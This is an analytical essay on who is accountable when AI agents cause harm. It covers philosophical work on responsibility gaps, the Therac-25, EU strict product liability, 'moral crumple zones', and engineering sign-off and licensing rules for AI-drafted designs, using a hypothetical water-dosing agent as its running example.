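Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has shown when these gaps occur or why they would be a problem. On his definition, a gap occurs only if the system's autonomy is what makes it unfair to blame anybody. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She cannot predict what it will do, and it injures bystanders, but she is plainly to blame. So autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice, and a gap can occur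 only if everyone took proper care. But people who take proper care with an ordinary machine are not to blame when it fails either, so it is hard to say what difference the system's autonomy makes.

The usual worry about responsibility gaps is that people will stop being careful if nobody can fairly blame them. Königs answers that others can still blame, sue and punish anyone who is careless.

That is right about what careless people deserve, but their behaviour depends on whether they expect to be caught. Königs's engineer designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle by herself, a simplification he makes to avoid the problem of many hands. At the waterworks, a careless developer could blame dozens of colleagues, the utility's settings and an old sensor. Proper care is also less clearly defined, because water engineers have had more than a century to agree on how to look after chlorine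 equipment and only a few years with AI agents. A developer can therefore more easily claim to have done enough.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that nobody can coherently accept that responsibility gaps exist and be unconcerned about them. He argues that a gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity must bother somebody to be a calamity. Königs had anticipated this objection and said that if the word "gap" already implies a problem, he would deny that there are gaps. Champagne accepts that this position would be consistent, so their disagreement is partly about what "gap" means.

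Champagne also denies that engineers could ever foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does. He thinks that if such a robot started murdering people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. But the builder does make a difference to how any system an engineer is likely to meet behaves. A dosing agent that the company trained to favour cheap chemicals is more likely to underdose than one trained to favour safety, and the company is responsible for that difference.

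Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and welcomes some responsibility gaps. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when doctors had to ration ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Danaher argues that passing it to a machine can relieve people of the burden with less moral and psychological harm. He claims only that this is sometimes an advantage, and admits that some systems would make tragic choices harder.

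The nearest case at the waterworks is choosing which district loses water pressure first in a drought. The agent could spare a manager that decision, but only if someone has already told it how to weigh a hospital against a school. That person has made much the same choice in calmer circumstances, which might well be an improvement. But people in the district that loses its water can still ask why, so sparing the manager's feelings does not justify a gap in accountability.

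### Many hands and the Therac-25

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands in 1980. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm that involves computers. The others are treating software bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and software companies claiming ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them.

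Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died. The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Minor faults were so common that operators routinely pressed a key to continue, as this operator did.

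An earlier model had separate hardware that would have stopped the beam, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation, after patients had already been hurt, the company told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. The difficulty of dividing blame among a programmer, managers, hospitals and regulators does not mean that nobody was at fault for the deaths.

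The Therac-25 did not learn or choose its own course of action, so Nissenbaum's barriers do not depend on AI, but AI makes two of them worse. A physicist at the Tyler hospital and the operator found the fault by retyping the prescription until the malfunction recurred. Programmers could then correct the code, but if an AI agent that sets doses makes a bad decision, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

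People are also more tempted to blame a computer that seems like a colleague. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the consulting firm BCG, summarises a study of more than 1,200 managers by the firm's researchers. When the researchers presented an AI as an employee, the managers found 18% fewer errors. Individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, said in Fortune (2026) that firms cannot let people mentally transfer responsibility to software.

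### A proof that responsibility can run out

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga set out to prove that for some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They suppose that each type of outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, to be shared among the members of the group, human or artificial. They then lay down four axioms:

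1. *Attributability*: a member can have a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
2. *Foreseeability*: a member's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome, considering what it knew and did.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and at least one AI agent. The dosing agent and the operator form such a loop if the agent sets a rate, the operator overrides it, and the agent then adjusts to the override. The symbol |C_min| stands for the total number of people and AI agents in the smallest such loop, which is 2 here.

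An agent's autonomy, for this purpose, is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in these loops. The paper argues that no member of the loop can predict its joint result with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share can be larger than that. Nobody outside the loop can have a share, because outsiders did not affect the result. All the shares together therefore come to at most

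|C_min| × (1 − Λ)

Completeness requires a total of 1, which is out of reach if

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for a loop of two and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for a loop of four. The table shows some worked cases.

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Λ | Largest share for each | Largest total | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
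| 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

At the same level of autonomy (0.6), all the responsibility can be assigned in a loop of four but not in a loop of two, which is the opposite of what the problem of many hands would suggest. Removing the operator would work even better, because the theorem does not apply to a loop with no person in it. But it would be strange if removing the only person watching the water were the way to make someone accountable for it.

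The totals also include the machine's share. Most writers in this debate assume that only people can bear responsibility. If they are right, the operator in a loop of two could bear at most 1 − Λ, and some responsibility would go unassigned at any level of autonomy above zero.

The main problem is with the axioms. Suppose someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and fires. The stranger had a one-in-six chance of dying, so the foreseeability axiom limits the shooter's responsibility to at most a sixth. Most people would say the shooter is fully responsible, because there was no good reason to take the risk. Under the same axiom, a company that recklessly released a dangerous agent would escape nearly all responsibility if each disaster was unlikely.

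The argument about prediction also contains an error. If something happens nine times out of ten, anyone can give it a probability of 0.9 without understanding the agent. A proof in the paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the main argument omits it. The paper reports that 3,000 simulated groups fitted the theorem perfectly, but the simulation calculated the threshold and the unassigned share from the theorem's own formulas, so it could not have exposed the mistake. In the worked examples, a hospital's AI agents score 0.175 and a trading firm's score 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667 for a loop of three. These scores are also invented, and the paper leaves measuring real systems to later work.

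The completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed total, so assigning more to one person leaves less for everyone else. But two people who plan a murder together are each fully guilty of it. Courts do not always divide liability either. Under joint and several liability, someone with a single, indivisible injury can recover the whole sum from any of the parties who caused it, and those parties then divide the cost among themselves. If the software company and the utility each owed the residents the full amount, each would have a share of 1, for a total of 2, and nothing would be left unassigned.

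The paper concedes that the impossibility result no longer holds if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and it suggests assigning responsibility to coalitions. At most, the theorem rules out one strict way of dividing responsibility among individuals, and the law has long had other ways to divide it.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

Someone could volunteer to take responsibility. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) compares this to consent. He argues that just as people can give permission simply by saying yes, they can declare themselves answerable for harm that an AI system caused, and thereby become answerable, even after the harm has happened. He rejects an earlier proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that military commanders must accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm the autonomous weapons under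 their command might do.

Answerability seems to be the right kind of responsibility to volunteer for. People can commit to explaining what happened, but agreeing to be punished does not make them deserve it, just as volunteering to serve a friend's prison sentence would not make an innocent person deserve it. Their explanation will be limited, though, by their access to the facts. If the chief engineer promised to answer for the agent but had no right to see the company's test results, she could offer the residents little more than an apology.

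In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that developers are morally entangled with the systems they build and should take responsibility for the harm these systems do, whether or not they want to and even if they are not to blame. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but it would be rude of them to act as if it had nothing to do with them.

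Entanglement with the agent explains why a developer who heard about the outbreak should feel more than a bystander would. It is less useful for deciding who should do what next, because the person who wrote the code for the weekly report and the person who trained the agent are both entangled with it. If everyone who is entangled has a duty to act, each may leave it to the others.

### Companies and liability without fault

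A company can be at fault even if none of its employees is. Suppose one team trained the dosing agent, another wrote the pump limits, and both did careful work, but nobody had the job of checking how the two behaved together. The company should have assigned someone to check. It can also explain what happened, pay the victims and change its procedures.

Punishing a company is harder because, in a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci repeat, it has "no soul to blame and no body to kick". A fine falls on people who may have had nothing to do with the decision. If the town owns the utility, the residents could pay for their own compensation through their water bills.

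Strict liability allows compensation without having to establish who was at fault. Nissenbaum recommended it for much software in 1996, partly because it would give producers a reason to take extra care. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies this kind of liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

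Under the new rules, victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that come from updates under their control, and a utility that substantially modified its dosing agent could become liable as its manufacturer. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

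These rules would help the residents of a European town much more than a theory of blame would. A company could no longer avoid paying by showing that it had taken reasonable care with a machine it could not predict. It would still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law removes that defence. A maker of AI agents might try this defence, but it would be hard to apply to underdosed water, which any water engineer would know to test for.

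The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, so it would not help someone whom an AI system wrongly refused a loan. Compensation also does not explain what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", or relying on new liability rules without changing how people behave. An insured company may find it cheaper to settle a claim than to answer questions about it.

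Existing law needed to change because lawyers had disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. But that doubt applied to ordinary programs as much as to AI agents, and the remedy was to extend an old kind of liability to software.

### A named owner for each agent

Managers increasingly hear that every AI agent needs a named human owner. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% of the 29 experts *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG consulted in September 2026 agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision-makers. The organisers advised firms to name an accountable human for every decision. BCG's experiment suggests that managers check less carefully when they think of an AI as an employee. If so, reminding them that a person is accountable may help. With a named person, the residents would also know whom to ask.

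A named owner with little control can become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had left them badly prepared to fly without it.

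Office workers can be in a similar position without any crash. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, including five at banks where software approves or refuses loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Another saw the system approve one customer and refuse that customer's friend in a very similar situation, and could only apologize. Some knew about circumstances that the system had ignored, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster, but had few ways to correct the decision. The workers had to answer for decisions that the AI had made, which Lee and colleagues call "accountability-authority asymmetry". The sample is small, and the study did not include interviews with customers or the managers who bought the software.

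*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. Its loan officers could not override the AI, and the reasons it gave often made little sense to them. For example, it might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. Many officers did not want to look ignorant, so they gave customers familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when these had nothing to do with the decision. Customers noticed that the explanations did not fit, and some switched banks.

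People who are pressed for an explanation they don't have may give a false one. Bank clerks had to pass on refusals from head office long before AI, but somebody there knew the reason, and the clerk could ask. If nobody at the bank knows the reason, asking a superior no longer helps. The moral crumple zone is an old problem that AI makes worse, at least where the system's decisions are hard to explain.

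An agent should still have an owner who is able to do the job. At the waterworks, that person needs the power to switch the agent off or tighten its limits without asking permission, and the right to see the software company's test results. They should also be free to refuse the role if the utility will not grant these. The chief engineer could meet those conditions, but the night-shift operator probably could not. The software company should also name someone who must answer the chief engineer's questions, because the company knows things about the agent that the utility cannot find out for itself.

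## Deciding who signs and what the signature certifies

An owner who has to answer for the dosing agent will probably also have to sign something, and an engineer's signature can have a precise legal meaning. In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, and many kinds of public work need drawings and reports that carry a licensed engineer's seal, an ink or electronic stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. By applying the seal, the engineer takes professional responsibility for the document's contents.

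Seals are easy to copy, and Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, reports a national rise in forged ones, often from freelancers who advertise online and use real engineers' licence numbers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes licensing exams and model laws for the state boards. One of its committees heard a proposal to replace the stamp with the kind of digital authentication banks use, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026). Better authentication would show who signed, but not whether that person had done enough to be entitled to sign, which depends on the rule of responsible charge.

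### What responsible charge requires

Under the NCEES model law, an engineer in responsible charge controls the work directly and supervises it in person. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* is stricter, requiring the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them does not qualify as responsible charge.

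The rule therefore governs how a design came about as well as how good it is. If two engineers held identical drawings, only the one who directed the work could properly seal them. This distinction matters because drawings don't show which alternatives the designer rejected, or whether the designer ever saw the data on the condition of the old pipes. Someone who took part in the work knows these things and can answer questions about them.

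States define responsible charge differently. In North Carolina, Evans explains, the engineer must keep records of the work and bears the burden of demonstrating responsible charge.

### One engineer and two AI drafts

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the rule to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In this hypothetical case, a licensed environmental engineer has strong technical skills but is less confident as a writer. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of data from a site the engineer has observed for over a year, and plans for modifying the groundwater equipment there. The mentor who used to check the engineer's reports has retired, so the engineer uses AI to draft both the report and the plans. The drafting tool is new to the market, and the engineer has never used it.

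The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client does not learn about the AI. The report is satisfactory, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The client finds that dimensions in the plans don't line up and that safety features required by local regulations are missing.

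The board considered whether it was ethical to use AI for the report, whether it was ethical to use it for the plans, and whether the engineer had to tell the client.

The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent in the subject and had checked the text well enough to keep it under their direction and control. But they had put the client's private information into the AI software without permission and had left out needed technical citations. The board reasoned that uploading the information to an "open-source interface" was like placing it in the public domain. Using open-source software does not always expose information, since an engineer can run it on a computer that sends nothing to anyone. The duty to ask permission would apply if the information went to an outside company.

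Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself either, but the board found that the engineer had misused it by failing to maintain responsible charge. The board said AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

The board's discussion of disclosure conflicts with its conclusion. In the discussion, the board says that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, so the duty to give credit for engineering work warranted disclosure. It then concludes that the engineer had no ethical obligation to disclose the AI unless the contract required it, although engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. The conclusion seems closer to the truth about credit, because leaving a drafting tool's name off the plans does not wrong the tool. But the client had a different interest in disclosure, because a client who knew that an unfamiliar tool had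 drafted the plans might have arranged an independent check before relying on them.

The board also seems to have treated the two documents inconsistently. The engineer reviewed both after the AI had drafted them, so a literal reading of NSPE's definition would seem to rule out the report too. The best explanation is that the engineer was much more involved in the report. They knew the site, refined the AI's instructions over several attempts and could trace each claim to a source. It is also easier to check a false statement than to notice a missing safety feature. An engineer who has worked through a design from the beginning knows what it must include, and so is more likely to notice an omission.

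### From the chief engineer's stamp to the CD-ROM

The board said the key question was whether AI is a new tool for the engineer's toolbox or "something more," but never answered it directly. In its ruling on disclosure, the board likens AI to other design software. Elsewhere, it compares AI to an engineering intern, whose recommendations a supervisor must challenge and understand before accepting. The earlier cases show why the choice of comparison matters.

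In NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that he had no time to review in detail, because he trusted the staff who had drawn them. The board found this unethical. It read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would apparently have had to do all the work personally. Many engineers objected that firms did not operate that way.

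The board softened its position in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which concerned computer-aided drafting and design. One engineer sealed documents he had prepared on such a system, and another sealed documents that people under his direction had prepared on one. The board ruled that both acted ethically, provided they checked and reviewed the plans "in some detail". It added that the code should reflect prevailing practice and not impose an impossible standard. It also foresaw that engineers might be tempted to accept a computer's solution without fully understanding it, because the system had worked well before. The case's introduction named artificial intelligence as the next step.

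Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, shows a limit to this tolerance. A chemical engineer who has never designed or built facilities receives an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promises to let users design anything, even a highway, by pointing and clicking. The engineer orders it and starts offering design services. The board found this unethical and compared the product to a diploma mill, since software can help a competent engineer but can't supply missing competence.

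These precedents support treating AI as a tool when an engineer uses it to draft something they could have designed themselves. They fit less well when the AI makes the engineering decisions. A better precedent for that situation is NSPE's Case 20-2, *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, although it doesn't involve AI. A public agency decides how to repair its underground utility lines and hires a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer is qualified to do the design and reviews the drawings, but makes none of the engineering decisions and never receives the data on the condition of the lines. When the agency asks for a seal, the board says providing it would be unethical. It warns against "plan-stamping", or sealing plans without having been responsible for the design.

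If an AI system replaces the agency in this case, the same moral judgment applies, because the engineer has still reviewed somebody else's decisions without knowing enough to have made them. But the board suggested that the agency's own engineers seal the drawings because they had made the decisions, and when an AI system has made them, there are no such engineers. An engineer must either become involved early enough to take charge of the design or redo enough of it to make it their own.

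### Constraints and tests as direction

Suppose an engineer at the invented waterworks gives an AI tool the brief for the new dosing-room pipes in the evening and finds finished drawings in the morning. Under NSPE's definition, checking the drawings carefully and then signing them would not be enough. But the engineer did write the brief, and might also have set dozens of constraints and a series of automatic tests. Whether that counts as direction and control will probably matter more as AI tools work alone for longer.

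There is a reasonable case that setting constraints for an AI system can count as supervising its design work. Engineers may leave decisions to others under their supervision, and they don't watch human designers draw every line. Case 24-2 describes the responsible use of AI as beginning with "solution guidelines and constraints". An engineer who specifies the pipe pressures, the distances between chemicals and the space around each valve has already made many of the important decisions.

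A certifying engineer does not need to have been present for all the work. NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization* describes an earlier case in which technicians visited and photographed sites without a professional engineer present. A competent engineer then carefully reviewed their material and certified that they had carried out the evaluations in accordance with engineering principles. The board found this ethical. However, the technicians were gathering evidence for the engineer to assess, which is different from deciding on a design.

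The main objection is that constraints and tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. Chlorine gas is heavier than air, so a leak collects near the floor and the detector belongs there. If the brief requires only a detector within two metres of the pump, the tool could put one on the ceiling and pass every test. The engineer would probably notice this when discussing the room's safety with a human designer, but could easily miss it among 60 finished drawings.

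Constraints and tests can amount to direction if they settle the decisions that safety depends on, and if the engineer can explain why the finished design satisfies them. A brief to "fit the equipment into this room at the lowest cost" leaves nearly all the engineering to the tool, whereas one that specifies where a leak would go, who must be able to reach the shut-off valve and what should happen in a power cut contains the engineer's own judgment.

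They still don't replace the engineer's involvement during the work. If the tool produces a layout in ten minutes, the period from "conception to completion" is too short for the engineer to intervene usefully. The engineer can make time by having the tool stop after it chooses a concept, after it sizes the pipes, after it arranges the room and before it issues the drawings. Four half-hour reviews would turn a ten-minute job into one of just over two hours, which is still fast. At each stop, the engineer could compare the alternatives and have the tool redo the step.

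Some firms will find even this too slow, and they could cite Case 90-6. If the code must reflect prevailing practice, and most engineers come to sign designs that an AI completed overnight, the board might relax its standard again. It would be a mistake to do so for that reason alone. The people who prepared plans for the chief engineer in Case 86-2 were graduates and licensed engineers whom he could question, and who could lose their own jobs or licences over bad work. The board would do better to base any change on measurements of how many planted errors engineers catch in finished AI designs than on how many engineers ignore the rule.

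### When the AI is the product

The dosing agent is harder to fit under responsible charge than a set of drawings because it makes most of its decisions after the engineer signs. But even in an ordinary waterworks, the engineer's seal covers the design of the plant, not every dose, and the operator's certificate covers the daily decisions. Federal guidelines from 1999 call for each community water system in the United States to be in the responsible charge of a certified operator. They also call for certifying operating staff who make process control decisions that affect public health.

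An agent that changes doses without approval makes operating decisions, but it cannot hold an operator's certificate. Simple automatic controllers also change doses, but an engineer can write the formula they follow into a sealed document, which nobody can do for the dosing agent. If the utility assumes that the engineer's seal covers the agent's choices, while the engineer assumes that the operator is still in charge of them, no qualified person has accepted responsibility for them. This concern is stronger in degree because the familiar division between designing a plant and running it no longer determines who is in charge.

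The utility can fix this by stating exactly what each person certifies. The chief engineer could certify that a particular version of the agent passed specified tests, that it cannot exceed certain pump rates, and that the plant will hand control to the operator under listed conditions. An inquiry could later check whether these claims were true. Certifying that "the agent is safe" would be much vaguer and would promise more than the engineer can know. A certified operator would have to separately accept responsibility for the agent's daily operation, and only if they had the means to supervise it.

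Engineers at the software company face an older version of the problem. NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* recounts Case 96-4, in which an engineer tests software for controlling facilities such as nuclear plants and water-quality systems. The software passes under existing standards, but the engineer knows that it might not meet a new draft standard that is coming. More tests would take at least six months, be expensive and put the client at a disadvantage. The board ruled that the engineer must recommend the tests and explain why they are needed. The company could weigh the financial pressures in its decision, but the engineer's technical recommendation should not depend on them.

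The ruling applies easily to AI. If researchers publish a new way of exposing dangerous behaviour in dosing agents a week before one is released, an engineer who knows about the method should tell the company, even if the agent has passed every test the contract requires. But the board left the final decision with the company, so the engineer has no authority to stop the release.

In Case 16-5 of the same document, an engineer on a carmaker's risk team has to consider an unavoidable crash involving a driverless car. The car could hit a pole and injure its passengers seriously but not fatally, or protect them and perhaps kill a pedestrian. The board told the engineer to state any safety concerns clearly, look for technical ways to reduce the risk and, if necessary, propose further study before anyone uses the system. The board also said that the car's prime ethical obligation is to minimise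 harm "to affect the least number of persons".

That last instruction is a poor specification. If the car has four passengers, hitting the pole hurts four people and hitting the pedestrian hurts one. Counting people would favour killing the pedestrian, while minimising harm would probably favour the pole. An engineer who coded the instruction as written would have to choose between the two. The duty to participate and raise concerns is more useful, but it leaves open who should approve the car for use.

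The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society adopted in 1999, requires software engineers to approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe". The software must also meet its specifications and pass appropriate tests. This standard suits the dosing agent better than responsible charge does, because approval depends on what the engineer has good reason to believe, not on whether they controlled every decision. Deciding what makes such a belief well founded is the hard part, and it is the purpose of a safety case. The code also has little force, since a programmer who ignores it may lose a membership but can carry on programming.

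NSPE has called for a stronger measure, licensure standards in safety-critical AI. The original position (NSPE, 2023) did not cover people who deploy AI systems, but the current one does, so it would apply to a utility that buys an agent and switches it on. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NSPE also called for a licensed engineer or other certified person to have the authority to approve or reject features of an AI project. The engineer in Case 96-4 lacked this authority.

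### How the guidance differs

Other engineering bodies have mostly written about engineers who use AI, and they agree that the engineer remains responsible. The American Society of Civil Engineers, for example, adopted a policy in July 2024 stating that AI cannot replace the professional judgment of a licensed engineer (ASCE 2024). The bodies differ on what the engineer must do before signing.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) sets the strictest test. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* require engineers who use AI to keep direct control of the work, use only data that a licensee has verified, and "be capable of reproducing the output" without any AI program. Engineers must also keep records of the input and output data.

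How strict this rule is depends on what "reproducing" means. If it means drawing the same pipe layout as the AI, line for line, no engineer could be sure of doing it. If it means reaching and defending an equivalent result with ordinary methods, the rule is a sensible test of competence, which the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM would fail. But even this reading rules out designs that are better than any a person could find. Suppose an AI searched a million pipe layouts and found one that cut the risk of a leak by half. An engineer might be able to verify that layout without being able to reproduce the search. A rule that required verification by independent methods would protect the public equally well and exclude fewer good designs.

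Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, comes close to that position in a 2026 note. In *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, Cortis, Edman and colleagues call sign-off a personal responsibility that engineers cannot delegate to tools. They write that engineers should approve only work they understand sufficiently and can justify. The note sorts uses of AI into three tiers of risk. Tidying text needs a basic review, and a preliminary analysis needs a competent engineer to cross-check it. Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements or formal sign-off needs formal verification and validation, traceable sources and independent review.

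This allows an engineer to treat an AI's work like any other outside input, which is more permissive and perhaps more realistic than NSPE's rule about taking part from the beginning. Its weakness is that a design can pass an independent review even if nobody understands why the AI chose it, so a great deal depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the research institute of the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), which represents engineering firms, interviewed 21 people from firms, public clients, technology vendors, insurers and lawyers, licensing authorities and AI consultancies. The report's main conclusion about signing is that responsible charge "cannot become passive oversight", and that licensed engineers must stay involved throughout the work and know enough to evaluate an AI's analysis for themselves. One public client was more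 relaxed about the method and cared only "whether the answer is right".

The institute chose its participants for their experience, so their agreement does not show what most engineers think. They suggested that courts may one day ask why an engineer did *not* use AI to review a design, a possibility most guidance overlooks. If AI becomes good at finding errors, refusing to use it could be careless.

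NCEES has been slower to turn principles into rules. Its members adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI (NCEES, 2025). *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, 2026), a letter to the state's licensees, includes the text. Under the statement, engineers must oversee and validate "all critical processes", check AI outputs independently and not use AI to work outside their competence. The statement also urges state boards to write specific guidelines. Idaho's board told licensees that the statement was not part of the state's law or rules.

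None of the 96 motions on the agenda for NCEES's annual meeting in August 2026 mentioned AI in its title, though many titles give little more than a rule number. Its other activity that year was mostly educational. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests that when an engineer has used AI, investigators ask whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and supervised it, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result. Cornett recommends starting with administrative work, such as scheduling, before using AI on anything that an engineer will seal.

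The table compares what each body would make of an engineer who only checks an AI's finished design.

| Body | What the signer must do | Is a final check enough? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Take part from conception to completion | No | Professional ethics |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Direct the work throughout and be able to reproduce the result without AI | No | Guidelines for applying binding state rules |
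| NCEES | Oversee critical processes and check outputs independently | Unclear | Position statement that states may adopt |
| Cortis and colleagues | Understand the work and be able to justify it | Possibly, with formal verification and independent review | Advice |
| ACEC Research Institute | Stay actively involved throughout | No | Advice to firms |

All five assume that an engineer can examine the work before it takes effect. None explains how anyone could be in responsible charge of 300 dosing changes a day that nobody approves.

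### Licensing the people who build AI

Most of this guidance reaches only people who already have a licence, and the developers of AI systems usually don't. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes to change that. She attributes the problem more to AI's creators than to the technology, because engineers either don't know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. Governments lack the expertise and speed to fix this alone, and people who sue technology companies have had little success.

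Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Within months, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help with diagnosis, care and predicting the spread of the virus. Some went from start to use in under four weeks. Studies found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma would require a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would have to train, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical standards developed by their profession, and they could lose their livelihood for falling below those standards.

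The best part of the proposal is that it would strengthen an engineer's position when refusing to approve a bad product. A company can replace an unlicensed developer who refuses with someone more obliging, but this would be harder if every possible replacement also had a licence to lose. Licensing would also apply before release, whereas a lawsuit can come only after somebody is hurt.

But a licence helps only if the law requires one, and American law has large gaps even for traditional engineering. Most states have some form of industrial exemption, which lets companies employ unlicensed engineers to design their own products. Some states have exempted utilities too. In September 2018, workers near Lawrence, Massachusetts, took an old gas main out of service while the sensors that controlled the pressure were still attached to it. The sensors detected falling pressure in the disused pipe,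 so the regulator valves sent more gas into the live ones. The fires and explosions killed one person and injured more than 20. No licensed professional engineer had sealed the plans, and state law did not require it. Federal investigators recommended ending the exemption for such work, and Massachusetts did so within months.

The regulators in that accident were simple automatic devices that worked as designed. The exemption was dangerous without any AI, and an AI controller that relies on a misleading sensor would make it dangerous in the same way. If lawmakers created a licence for AI engineers but kept the industrial exemption, many of the people Sharma has in mind could keep working without one.

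The United States has also tried licensing software engineers through an exam. NCEES introduced one in 2013, but only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. Supporters of licensing can reply, probably rightly, that few people will take a hard exam for a licence they don't need. But the exam policies that NCEES put to its members in 2026 would have reviewers consider the projected number of candidates before approving a new exam. An AI exam would have few candidates until the law required a licence, and a legislature would find it hard to require a licence until there was an exam.

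A deeper objection is that the exam may have too little settled knowledge to test. In 1999, the ACM opposed licensing software engineers partly because it thought a licence would give false assurance of competence. That objection is stronger for AI, because developers agree less on how to show that an agent will behave safely than water engineers, who broadly agree on how much chlorine kills which germs. An exam written in 2024 would also already be out of date in places. NCEES's president, Elizabeth Beckett, writes in *Licensure Exchange* that a licensing system designed from scratch might rely more on portfolios of work, peer assessment and continuing checks of skills. She would ask where new fields put the public at risk, and does not think everything needs a licence.

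These methods would stay useful longer than a single exam, but the peers would still need some shared idea of good work. Sharma might answer that people develop one by building a profession. Boiler engineers wrote standards before they completely agreed, and mandatory standards gave them a reason to agree. That is plausible over decades, but a licence granted in the meantime should not lead a utility to trust an agent more than its test results justify.

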